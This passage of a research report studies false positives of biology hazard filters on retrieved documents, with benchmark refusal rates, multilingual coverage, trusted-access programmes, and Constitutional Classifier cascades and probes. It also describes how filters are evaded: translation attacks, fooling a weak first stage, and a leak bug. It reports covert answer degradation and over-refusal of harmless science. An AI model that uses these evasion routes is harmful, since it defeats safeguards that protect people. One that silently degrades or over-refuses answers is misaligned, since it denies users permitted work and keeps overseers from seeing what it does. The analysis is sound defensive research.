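The choice of harmless items can change the measured false positive rate more than the choice of model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of the 144 prompts it should have answered, but 76.6% of the harmless tasks in *RefusalBench*. The *BioTIER* prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while the *RefusalBench* tasks involve detailed design work. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the 144 prompts, and the refusals of the two strictest models clustered in subjects close to dangerous research.

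A retrieval test should therefore sample documents separately by field and by file type. The fields should include those where trouble is likely, such as virology, microbiology, toxicology, pharmacology and molecular design, and one control field such as geology. The file types differ in what could mislead a filter:

| File type | What to collect | Likely cause of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts and reviews | Papers, theses, government bulletins | Names of pathogens and toxins |
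| Methods sections | Complete procedures from published papers | The same layout and detail as a hazardous protocol |
| Data tables and sequence files | Supplementary files, with and without their captions | Too little context to show what the data are for |
| Code | Analysis scripts, instrument software, defensive security tools | Terms such as "payload" and "injection", which have ordinary meanings |

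Published papers are a convenient source of test documents because editors and reviewers have already accepted them, though some contain dual-use material that experts will need to label. Matched sets, like those in *RefusalBench*, help explain the results. If a filter flags a purification method for a viral protein but passes the same method for a human protein, it is reacting to the organism, whereas if it flags both, it is reacting to the technique.

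Each document should carry notes that allow more detailed comparisons later. Marshall and colleagues recorded the subject, the type of biological agent, its name and taxonomic family, and the skill that a request implies. For documents, it would also be useful to record the language, file type, laboratory and year of publication.

Published benchmarks are much too small to measure the low false positive rates that retrieval requires. By the rule in the previous section, a filter that flagged none of *BioTIER*'s 144 harmless prompts could still have a rate of about 2%. Repeating each prompt does not help much, because it adds no new subjects.

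A test on documents can be larger without costing much. Six fields and four file types make 24 groups, so 3,000 documents per group would total 72,000. At 3,500 tokens per document and $0.30 per million tokens, screening them all costs about $76. If the filter flags 0.5%, two experts must each read 360 documents, which costs $3,600 in total at five minutes per document and $60 an hour. An operator with less money can use 600 documents per group, which is enough to support a rate below 0.5% for a group if the filter flags none of its documents.

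Operators should also repeat the test. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first run, three models' refusal rates on the dangerous prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on these prompts rose by 28 points, while its rate on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points, which shows that higher recall does not always bring more false positives.

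### Labelling borderline documents

Wrong labels distort both error rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an English benchmark for guard models labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, so a guard that correctly allows it is counted as missing a hazard. Doubtful cases are harder to label in science, and a general annotator or another language model may judge them by vocabulary, as the filter does. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their automated method cannot determine which refusals of borderline tasks were justified, and that this would take independent experts.

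A workable procedure for a retrieval filter is:

1. Write down what the filter should withhold, with examples from each field, before anyone labels a document.
2. Have two specialists label each flagged document independently as harmless, dual-use or hazardous. Mix in some unflagged documents and hide the filter's verdicts, so that the specialists do not simply defer to the filter.
3. Ask a third specialist to resolve disagreements, and label a document "disputed" if the disagreement persists.
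4. Report the false positive rate with and without the disputed documents.

If a filter flags 12 harmless and 9 disputed documents out of 3,000, its false positive rate is between 0.4% and 0.7%, depending on how many of the disputed documents are counted as harmless. Marshall and colleagues used a stricter process for *BioTIER*. Fifteen experts wrote the prompts, which then went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval. This produces reliable labels but tends to exclude the cases experts disagree on. Such cases come up regularly in real documents, so the test set for a filter that screens them should keep those cases.

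### Scientific field and language together

No published study appears to measure a filter's false positives across several scientific fields and several languages at once. Marshall and colleagues plan to add languages to *BioTIER* but have tested it only in English.

The nearest evidence covers one field and measures refusals by models rather than blocking by retrieval filters. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports refusals for 400 open-ended questions per language. GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). Three newer models refused almost none in any language. Because the benchmark has no questions from other fields, it cannot show whether GPT-4o refuses medical questions in Zulu more often than other questions in Zulu.

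*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) shows that a prompt's subject can affect refusals more in one language than in another. It tested small models on prompts that sound harmful, with and without an introduction that placed the request in a supreme court. For prompts about violence, the introduction raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 15% to 40% in French (25 points) and from 13% to 54% in German (41 points). The test measured a model's own refusals in legal settings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to filters on scientific documents.

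Suppose that an operator has measured a filter's false positive rate on general English pages (0.05%), English virology (0.5%) and general Portuguese pages (0.25%), and wants to estimate the rate for Portuguese virology. The result depends on why the filter makes mistakes:

| Assumption | Estimated rate | Questions that lose at least one of 30 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese adds no errors in virology | 0.5% | 14% |
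| The two increases add up | 0.7% | 19% |
| Each factor raises the scores by a fixed amount (bell-curve model) | 1.8% | 42% |
| The two ratios multiply | 2.5% | 53% |

The true rate could also lie outside this range. If the filter barely recognises Portuguese technical vocabulary, it may flag less virology in Portuguese than in English, and its recall will probably be low too. If Portuguese papers name local pathogens that appeared in the filter's training data only in warnings, it may flag more than 2.5%. Multiplication can also give impossible results, such as a 120% rate for a field with a 30% rate in English and a language that quadruples false positives.

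The operator therefore has to test Portuguese virology directly. A first test needs only four groups of documents, general and virology in each language, translated so that the content is the same. People who know the subject need to check the translations. For *HealMed*, two medical experts reviewed every translated item, and the project took 23 experts two years. The experts rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but their corrections still changed models' measured accuracy on multiple-choice and reasoning questions by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. A shift of that size in a filter's false positive rate would far exceed any difference in the table.

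## Who bears the cost of false positives outside English-speaking research

The harm from a withheld page depends on who needed it. If the filter removes the only bulletin on local conditions from the Brazilian researcher's search, the answer will rest on studies from other climates, and its disinfection advice may be wrong for Brazilian farms. In a literature review, the same false positive omits relevant evidence. A researcher who suspects a gap has to repeat the search by hand to find out what is missing and why.

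Some systems tell the user when a check has fired. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover web search results, files and content from connected services, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. These checks stop the request instead of withholding the page. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice explaining the fallback to a weaker model and does not necessarily lose the source.

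Even when a block is visible, Anthropic's suggestion to edit the message before retrying may not help if a search result caused the block. When a biology check stops a request, Anthropic also charges for the text the model has already read, and charges separately for the replacement answer. At Anthropic's list price of $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, 30 English pages of 3,000 tokens each cost 90 cents. The same pages in a language that needs twice as many tokens would cost $1.80.

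### Why silent omissions are harder to notice in a small literature

When a filter removes pages without a notice, researchers have to discover the gap themselves. In a large literature, other sources often report the same finding or cite the missing paper. If each related paper has, say, a 20% chance of citing it, the chance that at least one does is about 89% with ten related papers in the results and 36% with two. Theses and government bulletins probably attract fewer citations. If the chance per paper is 5%, two related papers would reveal the omission only about 10% of the time.

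Repeating the search rarely helps, because a filter tends to classify a page the same way every time. At a false positive rate of 2.5%, the highest of the earlier estimates for Portuguese virology, the same pages, about one in 40, would therefore be missing for everyone who uses the tool.

### How much science appears in other languages

The best counts of non-English evidence come from conservation research. For *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (2021), Tatsuya Amano and colleagues screened 419,679 peer-reviewed papers in 16 languages for evidence on whether conservation measures work. They found 1,234 relevant studies in languages other than English, about 22% of the total when combined with 4,412 in English. The non-English studies tended to have less robust designs, but adding them extended the geographical coverage of the English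 studies by 12% to 25% and the number of species covered by 5% to 32%.

Conservation papers should rarely trigger a hazard filter. But if virology had the same mix of languages, a false positive rate of 0.5% in English and 2.5% in the other languages would remove about 22 English studies and 31 from the smaller non-English literature.

The 22% is not an estimate for science as a whole. Over 95% of natural science journals in one major index publish in English, according to a figure cited in *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication* (2025). But an index of selected journals is a poor guide to theses, bulletins and national journals, which a web search also returns.

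Some non-English documents have an English equivalent. *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* points out that a scientist may publish the same work as a thesis in their first language and as a journal article in English. Losing the thesis to a false positive then matters less, unless it contains local data that the article leaves out.

Newer evidence suggests that counting only English papers misses a good deal of work. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (2025) reports that non-native English speakers in the early and middle stages of their careers had published fewer English papers than native speakers, but more papers in total when other languages were included.

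According to *Bioinformatics in Español* (2026), scientists used English, French and German about equally in the early 20th century, and English became the common language of science only in the 1970s. Much of the French and German literature from before then is probably online mainly as scans, so filters have to handle both another language and a difficult format.

### The existing burden of working in English

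When a filter wrongly blocks a page in a researcher's own language, the researcher often has to use one in English instead. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists about the time that working in English takes. According to Scientific American's summary, non-native speakers needed nearly twice as long as native speakers to read a text in English and up to 51% more time to write one. These figures are for the more heavily burdened groups, not averages for all non-native speakers.

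Language models have probably reduced this burden since the survey, because they can translate and summarise. This makes a false positive more harmful in one respect, because when the filter keeps a page from the model, the researcher also loses the model's help in reading it. This applies to English pages too. Researchers who work in other languages still read a great deal of English, so the false positives of an English-only filter already affect them, and wider coverage adds more.

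Withholding pages could also affect whose work gets read. Reguera (2025) argues in a microbiology journal editorial, *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation*, that the dominance of English amplifies the voices of those proficient in it. A search tool that drops more pages in other languages than in English would add to this effect, though none of these studies tested that.

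### Who qualifies for trusted access

Trusted access programmes could spare legitimate researchers most false positives, if the researchers who need access can get it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for life scientists.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Institutions ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use.

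Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users access to Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable but with looser safeguards for professional research. In September 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to add international partners. Life scientists could apply for the newer version by the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That page includes no country rule, so it is unclear whether the restriction to US organisations still holds.

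Anthropic's other offers to scientists mainly reduce the price:

| Programme | Who qualifies | Country rules | Effect on biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | Selected institutions with service agreements | None stated | More detailed replies on dual-use subjects |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted organisations; life scientists can apply | US only in September 2026; none stated for Mythos 5.2 | Looser safeguards for professional research |
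| Claude team plan for scientists | Lead researchers at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes, who can add their labs | Offered worldwide | None |
| AI for Science credits | Researchers with a suitable project, judged partly on their institution | Excludes residents of nine countries and some occupied regions | None in the standard programme |

Anthropic announced the team plan in August with 10,000 seats, free at the standard level and $15 a month at the premium level. It told biologists and chemists that they would still be limited to its Opus models. The terms require a principal investigator or equivalent, so a student or a farm adviser cannot apply alone.

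The credits are worth up to $50,000 per project. Anthropic excludes residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria, and applies a biosecurity assessment to every application. Excluding China alone affects a very large research community, which published 28.9% of the world's papers in 2022, according to *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication*. These rules cover the credits and may not apply to the verification programme.

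In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partner organisations around the world. That widens the reach of the credits, but they do not cover nonpublic models. The main exception was a scheme for rare disease research. Anthropic said that projects in the scheme that were likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Applications closed on August 2, 2026.

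The Brazilian researcher's options depend heavily on the employer. A university laboratory could apply for the team plan and the credits, but neither would normally loosen the biology checks. Access through OpenAI would require an institutional contract. The Life Sciences Verification Program was closed to Brazilian organisations in September and may or may not be open to them now. A state veterinary service might not count as a research institute for the cheaper seats.

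It is reasonable to demand proof of biosafety controls before loosening a safeguard, but such rules favour institutions with compliance staff and existing contracts. Researchers who lack both may be the ones who depend most on local sources. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default, which could conflict with an institution's confidentiality rules. Anthropic describes an interim exception for some cybersecurity customers but none for life scientists.

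### Whether an exemption reaches the retrieval filter

Users admitted to a programme may still have pages blocked. OpenAI describes its exemption as permission for the models to give more detailed responses and does not mention retrieved pages, so an approved user could have a looser check on replies but the same filter on search results.

For Anthropic, the exemption is more likely to extend to retrieved content. This is an inference from the fact that the checks on Fable cover everything the model reads and Mythos differs from Fable mainly in its safeguards. IntuitionLabs' consultancy report *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) cites Anthropic's developer documentation as stating that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers in the same categories as Fable 5. If so, trusted users would still be subject to checks, but looser ones.

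A model provider's exemption also has no effect on a filter that someone else runs. If a university's search tool screens documents before sending them to the model, the university has to recognise the researcher's status in its own system. Approved researchers can check whether their exemption applies to a filter by running the same harmless documents through a standard account and an exempt one. If the filter removes the same pages for both accounts, the exemption does not apply.

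### The fairness argument for covering more languages

Speakers of a language that safeguards don't cover can get less protection from the same product. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies of language model safety and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated languages with little digital text. They cite tests in which GPT-4 gave harmful replies 1% of the time in English and 35% of the time in such languages. These tests date from 2024 and measured a model's own replies, so they are weak evidence about current models or retrieval filters. The pattern of investment is still concerning, because if developers extend safeguards in order of commercial demand, the same communities will always be covered last.

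Hazardous technical content can lead to harm far from the person who reads it, so a filter protects people in every language community. But someone planning an attack close to home may well search in the local language, and their neighbours would then be in the most danger.

Partial coverage can also concentrate risk in the languages where filters are weakest. As filters improve in English and other major languages, people trying to evade them have more reason to use the remaining gaps, even if they do not speak the languages concerned. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier tests in which translation-based attacks succeeded against GPT-4 nearly 80% of the time, compared with less than 1% for English prompts. If misuse then came to light, a provider might hastily impose a very broad block on a language, and its speakers would be harmed by both the gap and the block.

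### The fairness argument against wider filters

Everyone benefits from a wider filter, but most of the added false positives affect people who read the newly covered languages. These readers often have fewer substitutes for a blocked document, spend more time on English sources, and are less likely to get an exemption. They also have little say in the rules. A provider that would not accept a 2.5% false positive rate for virology in English has no obvious justification for imposing it in Portuguese.

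False refusals can deny people knowledge that matters locally. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets an informative answer. In that example, a model refuses a question about history, but a filter that misreads local disease names could similarly block a veterinary search.

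At least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and Lucas and colleagues warn that governments can exploit the resulting infrastructure for censorship. A system that can silently withhold documents in a national language could be extended to other subjects. A narrow, published definition of hazardous content would make such a change easier to detect.

The two arguments can apply to the same language at once, as in the "double penalty" that Yoon and colleagues found in safety-trained models. Extending a filter with poor recall and many false positives to such a language would burden its speakers without protecting them much. Lucas and colleagues propose that affected communities help define harm, and that developers track resistance to attacks and false refusals together in each language.

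### Facts that would decide a particular case

Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is hazardous in each of two languages. In the first, the extended filter has 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, so it withholds about 625 harmless pages for each hazardous one it catches. In the second, it has 30% recall and a 2.5% false positive rate, so it withholds about 8,300 for each one it catches. The case for extending the filter is much weaker in the second language, unless hazardous pages are far more common there. If they were ten times as common, the filter would withhold about 830 harmless pages for each hazardous one it caught.

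Other facts affect how much each of those pages matters:

| Fact | Favours extending now | Favours waiting | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in the language | High | Low | Tests on prompts, replies and short statements |
| False positives in the affected fields | Rare | Frequent | Mostly English prompts and tasks |
| Hazardous pages in the language | An audit finds some | A large audit finds none | No figures in the studies cited here |
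| Alternative sources | Several | Few or none | Counts for conservation research |
| Result of a flag | A notice and a quick review | Silent removal | Providers' descriptions, without outcomes |
| Access to exemptions | Open to local institutions | Closed to them | Published rules, without admission figures |

Studies have measured the burden of working in English, at least for environmental scientists, and how guards on prompts and replies differ between languages. The claim that retrieval filters add to this burden is inferred from these two findings. None of the studies cited here measured how many pages such a filter withholds from researchers who work in other languages, or how often this changes their conclusions. Providers' figures do not supply this information either. R&D World notes that Anthropic published no absolute false positive rate when it updated its biology safeguards.

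To measure the effect directly, an operator could collect 300 real questions from researchers who work in the language, run each search with and without the filter, and ask a specialist who reads the language whether any withheld page would have changed the answer. If no answer would have changed, the filter affects fewer than about 1% of such questions, with 95% confidence. At 20 minutes per question and $60 an hour, the specialist's time would cost $6,000. The questions should come from several institutions, including some that do not qualify for trusted access, because a sample from well-connected laboratories would probably underestimate the harm.

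## Widening coverage at lower cost

The budgets so far assume that one guard model reads every page in full. A cascade avoids much of that work by running a cheap check on every page and an expensive check only on the pages the first one flags. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not screen retrieved documents, so only part of the evidence applies to a retrieval filter.

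### From two full checks to a cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The name refers to a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution", from which language models generated the training examples. The researchers paraphrased these examples and translated them into other languages to add variety. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and a second checked the reply as the model generated it and could stop it midway.

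With both classifiers, the model refused over 95% of a test set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to produce replies that looked harmless on their own. This was more robust but more expensive. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe.

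A linear probe computes a score from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model produces for every token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This adds almost no computation because the main model produces the activations anyway. In one example from the paper, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate guard takes about 8 billion.

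The final system works like this:

1. The main model reads the prompt and begins its reply, and the probe scores the activations as they appear. The score is a running average, so a single odd word does not trigger it.
2. If the score stays low, nothing else happens. This was the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
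4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. It refuses only if the combined score is too high.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges the probe sent on. A first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing.

### What the percentages are relative to

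| System | Computing for safeguards (first row = 100%) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

These percentages compare each system with the older safeguards, whereas the 23.7% is relative to the computing cost of running the main model. Taking 3.5% of 23.7% gives about 0.8%, close to the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same safeguards would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper main model.

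The cascade accounts for only part of the savings. Computing fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a factor of 3 came from a newer classifier and better engineering, and about 1.8 came from the cascade. The probe then reduced the total by another factor of 8, mainly because the small classifier had processed everything and used about 77% of the computing.

A serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The figure in the last row is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. If the final system were no more robust than the one in the row above, testers would still have found one weakness or none about half the time.

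The refusal rates are shares of all queries, and nobody checked which queries were harmless. Hazardous queries are rare enough that the rates should still be close to false positive rates. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design refused only 0.073% of queries in the later comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The simpler cascade in the third row refused even fewer queries.

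### What carries over to retrieved pages

The arithmetic of a cascade applies to any kind of content. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the formula:

cost = first stage + share passed on × second stage

The full check of 30 English pages in the earlier budget cost about 3.2 cents. If a first stage costs a third as much and passes 10% of pages on to the full check, the total falls to 1.4 cents. But a virologist's search might return 30 pages that all look suspicious, and screening them would cost 4.2 cents, more than the full check alone. At these prices, a cascade saves money only if the first stage passes on less than two thirds of the pages.

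According to the same study, a second stage delays only a small fraction of prompts. The fraction is much larger for questions that retrieve many pages. If each page has an independent 10% chance of being sent to the second stage, 96% of questions that retrieve 30 pages will wait for at least one second-stage check.

The 0.05% refusal rate does not apply to retrieval filters. It covers conversations on every subject, most of which have little to do with dangerous science. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their thresholds on a public collection of chat logs, whereas a retrieval filter would need thresholds set on documents. Their paper also gives no results by language.

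A separate guard can stop a page before the main model reads it, but a probe can score the page only afterward, because it uses the activations that reading produces. The system therefore has to hold back all output and tool calls until the probe has scored the page. If the score leads to a flag, the system must remove the page, return the model to its state just before that page, and process all the later pages again.

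At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, processing a 3,000-token page costs 3 cents. Removing page 10 of 30 means reprocessing the 20 pages after it, which costs 60 cents. Averaged over all questions, reprocessing after a probe's false flags costs about 0.7 cents per question at a false positive rate of 0.05%, but 6.5 cents at 0.5%, which is twice the price of the separate guard.

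A probe requires access to the model's activations, so only the model's developer or someone running an open-weight model can use one. It could be especially useful on scans. If the main model reads page images, a probe needs no transcription, which cost between 4.5 and 90 cents for 30 pages in the earlier example. It might also benefit from the main model's knowledge of languages that a small guard handles badly. No test results support either advantage yet.

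In their study of costs, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe that averaged over a whole prompt did worse on long prompts, because a short dangerous passage had little effect on the average. Using the highest value of a moving average avoids this problem, and would suit long documents such as an otherwise harmless thesis with one hazardous appendix.

The final system's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In a cascade, most of these false alarms lead to extra computation rather than refusals. But the probe contributes 55% of the combined score, so some of this bias could affect the final decision.

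### When the first stage is weak in one language

A second stage cannot flag a page that it never receives, so a cascade's recall can be no higher than that of its first stage. Suppose the second stage flags 80% of the hazardous pages it receives in either language:

| Pages | Hazardous pages passed on | Recall of the whole cascade |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 78% |
| Language the first stage handles badly | 50% | 40% |
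| Same language, with all pages passed on | 100% | 80% |

The remedy in the last row can be inexpensive. If the language makes up 5% of all the text and its pages skip the first stage, the cascade's total cost rises by about 7%. Lowering the first-stage threshold for that language would cost even less, but it works only if the first stage has some ability to distinguish hazardous pages from harmless ones in that language. Neither measure helps if the second stage also performs poorly in the language.

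To find this problem, an operator has to test each stage separately on the same hazardous documents, in each language. Reviewing flagged pages will not reveal it, because the missed pages are never flagged. An attacker also only has to fool the cheaper model.

### Checking fewer pages and less text

**Storing verdicts.** If the filter stores its verdict on each page, it needs to check the page only once, however many users open it. Suppose users fetch a million English pages a month, of which 300,000 are distinct. At the earlier price, storing verdicts reduces the bill from about $1,050 to $315. If the pages are scans that cost one cent each to parse, storing verdicts saves another $7,000. Small languages would probably benefit less. If users open each page only 1.2 times on average, the saving is 17%.

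The system should store each verdict under a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, because the contents at a web address can change. It also has to discard stored verdicts whenever the operator changes the filter. Stored verdicts work badly for a filter that reads the user's question along with the page, since the same page could receive different verdicts depending on the question. A stored mistake affects everyone who needs the page until a single correction restores it for all of them.

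Screening only the text that enters the model's context can lower the cost of a guard. Many systems divide pages into chunks and give the model only the most relevant ones. Suppose a search returns 300 chunks of 300 tokens each, and the model receives 20 of them. With 500 tokens of instructions per chunk, the guard processes 16,000 tokens instead of the 105,000 needed for 30 full pages, so the cost falls from 3.2 cents to about half a cent.

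Checking fewer chunks also reduces false positives. At a rate of 0.05% per chunk, 20 checks affect about 1% of questions, compared with 14% for 300 checks. However, a hazard may be recognisable only when several passages appear together. Checking the 20 chunks again as a single text would add about 6,500 tokens, or 0.2 cents. If an agent later opens the full page, that page needs another check, and a system that always gives the model full pages saves nothing.

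A filter can use a cheaper classifier to find pages on hazardous subjects and run the full check only on those. OpenAI's fast biology classifier is an example of this approach. If a similar classifier costs 1% as much as a full check and 3% of pages concern a hazardous subject, the total is 4% of the original cost, or about 0.13 cents for 30 pages. The Brazilian researcher with 30 pages on avian influenza would see no saving, since every page would still get the full check.

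A subject classifier is a promising first stage for other languages and for scans, because a page's subject should usually remain recognisable despite translation and parsing errors. Data files may not reveal their subject at all, so they should go directly to a check designed for their format.

These savings overlap, so an operator cannot simply multiply them. For example, if a subject classifier has already excluded 97% of pages, storing verdicts saves little on classification, though it may still save a lot on parsing.

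### Screening in parallel with other work

The filter can also screen pages while the system is still fetching others. Suppose 30 pages arrive 0.2 seconds apart and the filter needs 0.1 seconds for each. Screening them one by one after they have all arrived adds 3 seconds, while screening each page as it arrives adds only 0.1 seconds.

The main model can also start reading a page before the guard has finished checking it. If the model takes 2 seconds to read the pages and the guard takes 0.6, the filter adds no delay. As with a probe, the system has to hold back all output until the verdict arrives, and if the guard flags a page, the model has to process the later pages again.

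Small programming errors can defeat this arrangement. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. An agent could do more damage in that time by passing on a page's content or using it in another search.

### What each response to a flag costs the user

An operator can also make false positives less harmful without making them rarer:

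| Response | Cost of a false positive to the user | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the page | A source, perhaps without the user knowing | Almost none |
| Remove a passage | Part of a source, possibly the part that mattered | Locating the passage |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A less capable answer | Running a second model |
| Human review of every flag | A wait of hours or days, and some loss of privacy | About $5 per flag |
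| Notice with a route of appeal | The time to appeal, and the source until then | About $5 per appeal |

Removing a passage keeps most of the source but can distort it. If the filter cuts the conditions under which a disinfectant failed, the rest of the paper may seem to recommend that disinfectant. The system should mark the gap so the model and the user know something is missing.

Falling back to a weaker model suits prompts better than retrieved pages. Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal, which is true when the danger lies in the stronger model's abilities. If the danger lies in the page, a weaker model can still read it, as the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues showed for abstracts, so fallback limits only what the model can add.

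Fallback can also make a tool's results hard to interpret. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark the fallback rate was 100%. Software developers get automatic fallback only if they turn it on. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the system blocks their request and returns a reason.

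**Human review** is expensive because nearly all flags are false. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a million harmless pages produce 500 flags. Reviewing them at five minutes each and $60 an hour costs $2,500, more than twice the cost of screening the pages. At a rate of 0.5%, review costs $25,000. If users appeal one flag in ten, reviewing only the appealed flags cuts these costs to $250 and $2,500, and storing each corrected verdict prevents repeat appeals. But users can appeal only if they know that the system withheld something.

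### The dispute over invisible safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly redirected flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity. The model would answer requests about developing advanced language models, but less effectively and without the user being told. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original description of the methods, which included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

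AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and that one former White House adviser called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a more practical worry, that secrecy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or using it for research in the public interest. Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

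The episode suggests that a low rate of intervention does not reassure people who cannot see when it happens. Any AI researcher who got a poor answer could suspect the safeguard, even if it was unlikely to be the cause. A search tool that silently drops pages creates a similar problem for literature reviewers, who are supposed to report what they excluded. The evidence is limited because the critics were mostly people whose own field the safeguard targeted, and nobody surveyed ordinary users or measured how many answers it had spoiled.

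Anthropic explained the purpose of secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, it said, can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but it gave no figures for the difference.

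The same trade-off applies to retrieval, because notices would help an attacker find out which languages and formats the filter covers. But more false positives are acceptable in a visible filter if users can recover the pages. Suppose a silent filter wrongly withholds 500 pages in a million and a visible one withholds 1,000. If users recover 80% of the 1,000 by appealing or opening the pages themselves, they lose only 200. The visible filter is better for them as long as they recover more than half.

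Naming a hazardous page in a notice would help a malicious user find it. One compromise is to name pages that score just above the threshold, where false positives are most likely, and to give only the number and general subject of pages that score much higher. Users should be able to appeal in both cases. A reviewer who reads the language can then release a page without the system first revealing its address.

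## Deciding which gaps to close first

An operator who can make only one improvement has to choose among adding a language, adding a file format and improving the English filter. Improving the English filter belongs in the comparison because a user who cannot get a hazardous page in Portuguese may be able to get the same content in English.

### What a guard achieves on English pages

Unlike most of the studies in earlier sections, Nawal and colleagues tested a guard on retrieved documents. The test was part of AgentReveal, their framework for studying how web retrieval makes agents less safe. They collected 1,498 English web pages for 320 harmful requests, and a language model rated each page from 1 (argues against the harmful behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). When they ran Llama Guard 3 8B, by now an older guard, on the pages alone, it flagged 39.4% of the pages rated 5.

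The guard also flagged 18.8% of the pages that argued against the behaviour. If those pages count as harmless, Youden's J is only about 0.21, so the guard was poor at distinguishing instructions from warnings. The requests covered cybercrime, copyright and misinformation as well as chemical and biological harm, so the guard's 39.4% recall is at best a rough guide to recall on hazardous science. A filter trained for that purpose should do better. Still, an operator who has never tested its English filter on documents should not assume that it has the 80% recall used in earlier examples.

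In a second test, the researchers gave the same guard 577 pairs of a harmful request and a page. About half of the pages enabled the behaviour and half opposed it. They repeated the test with a neutral request to summarise each page, and added 488 harmless trivia questions with matching pages. The table gives the share that the guard flagged:

| What the guard read | Harmful request | Neutral request | Trivia question |
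|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 97.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Page alone | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| Request and page together | 86.1% | 35.0% | 0% |

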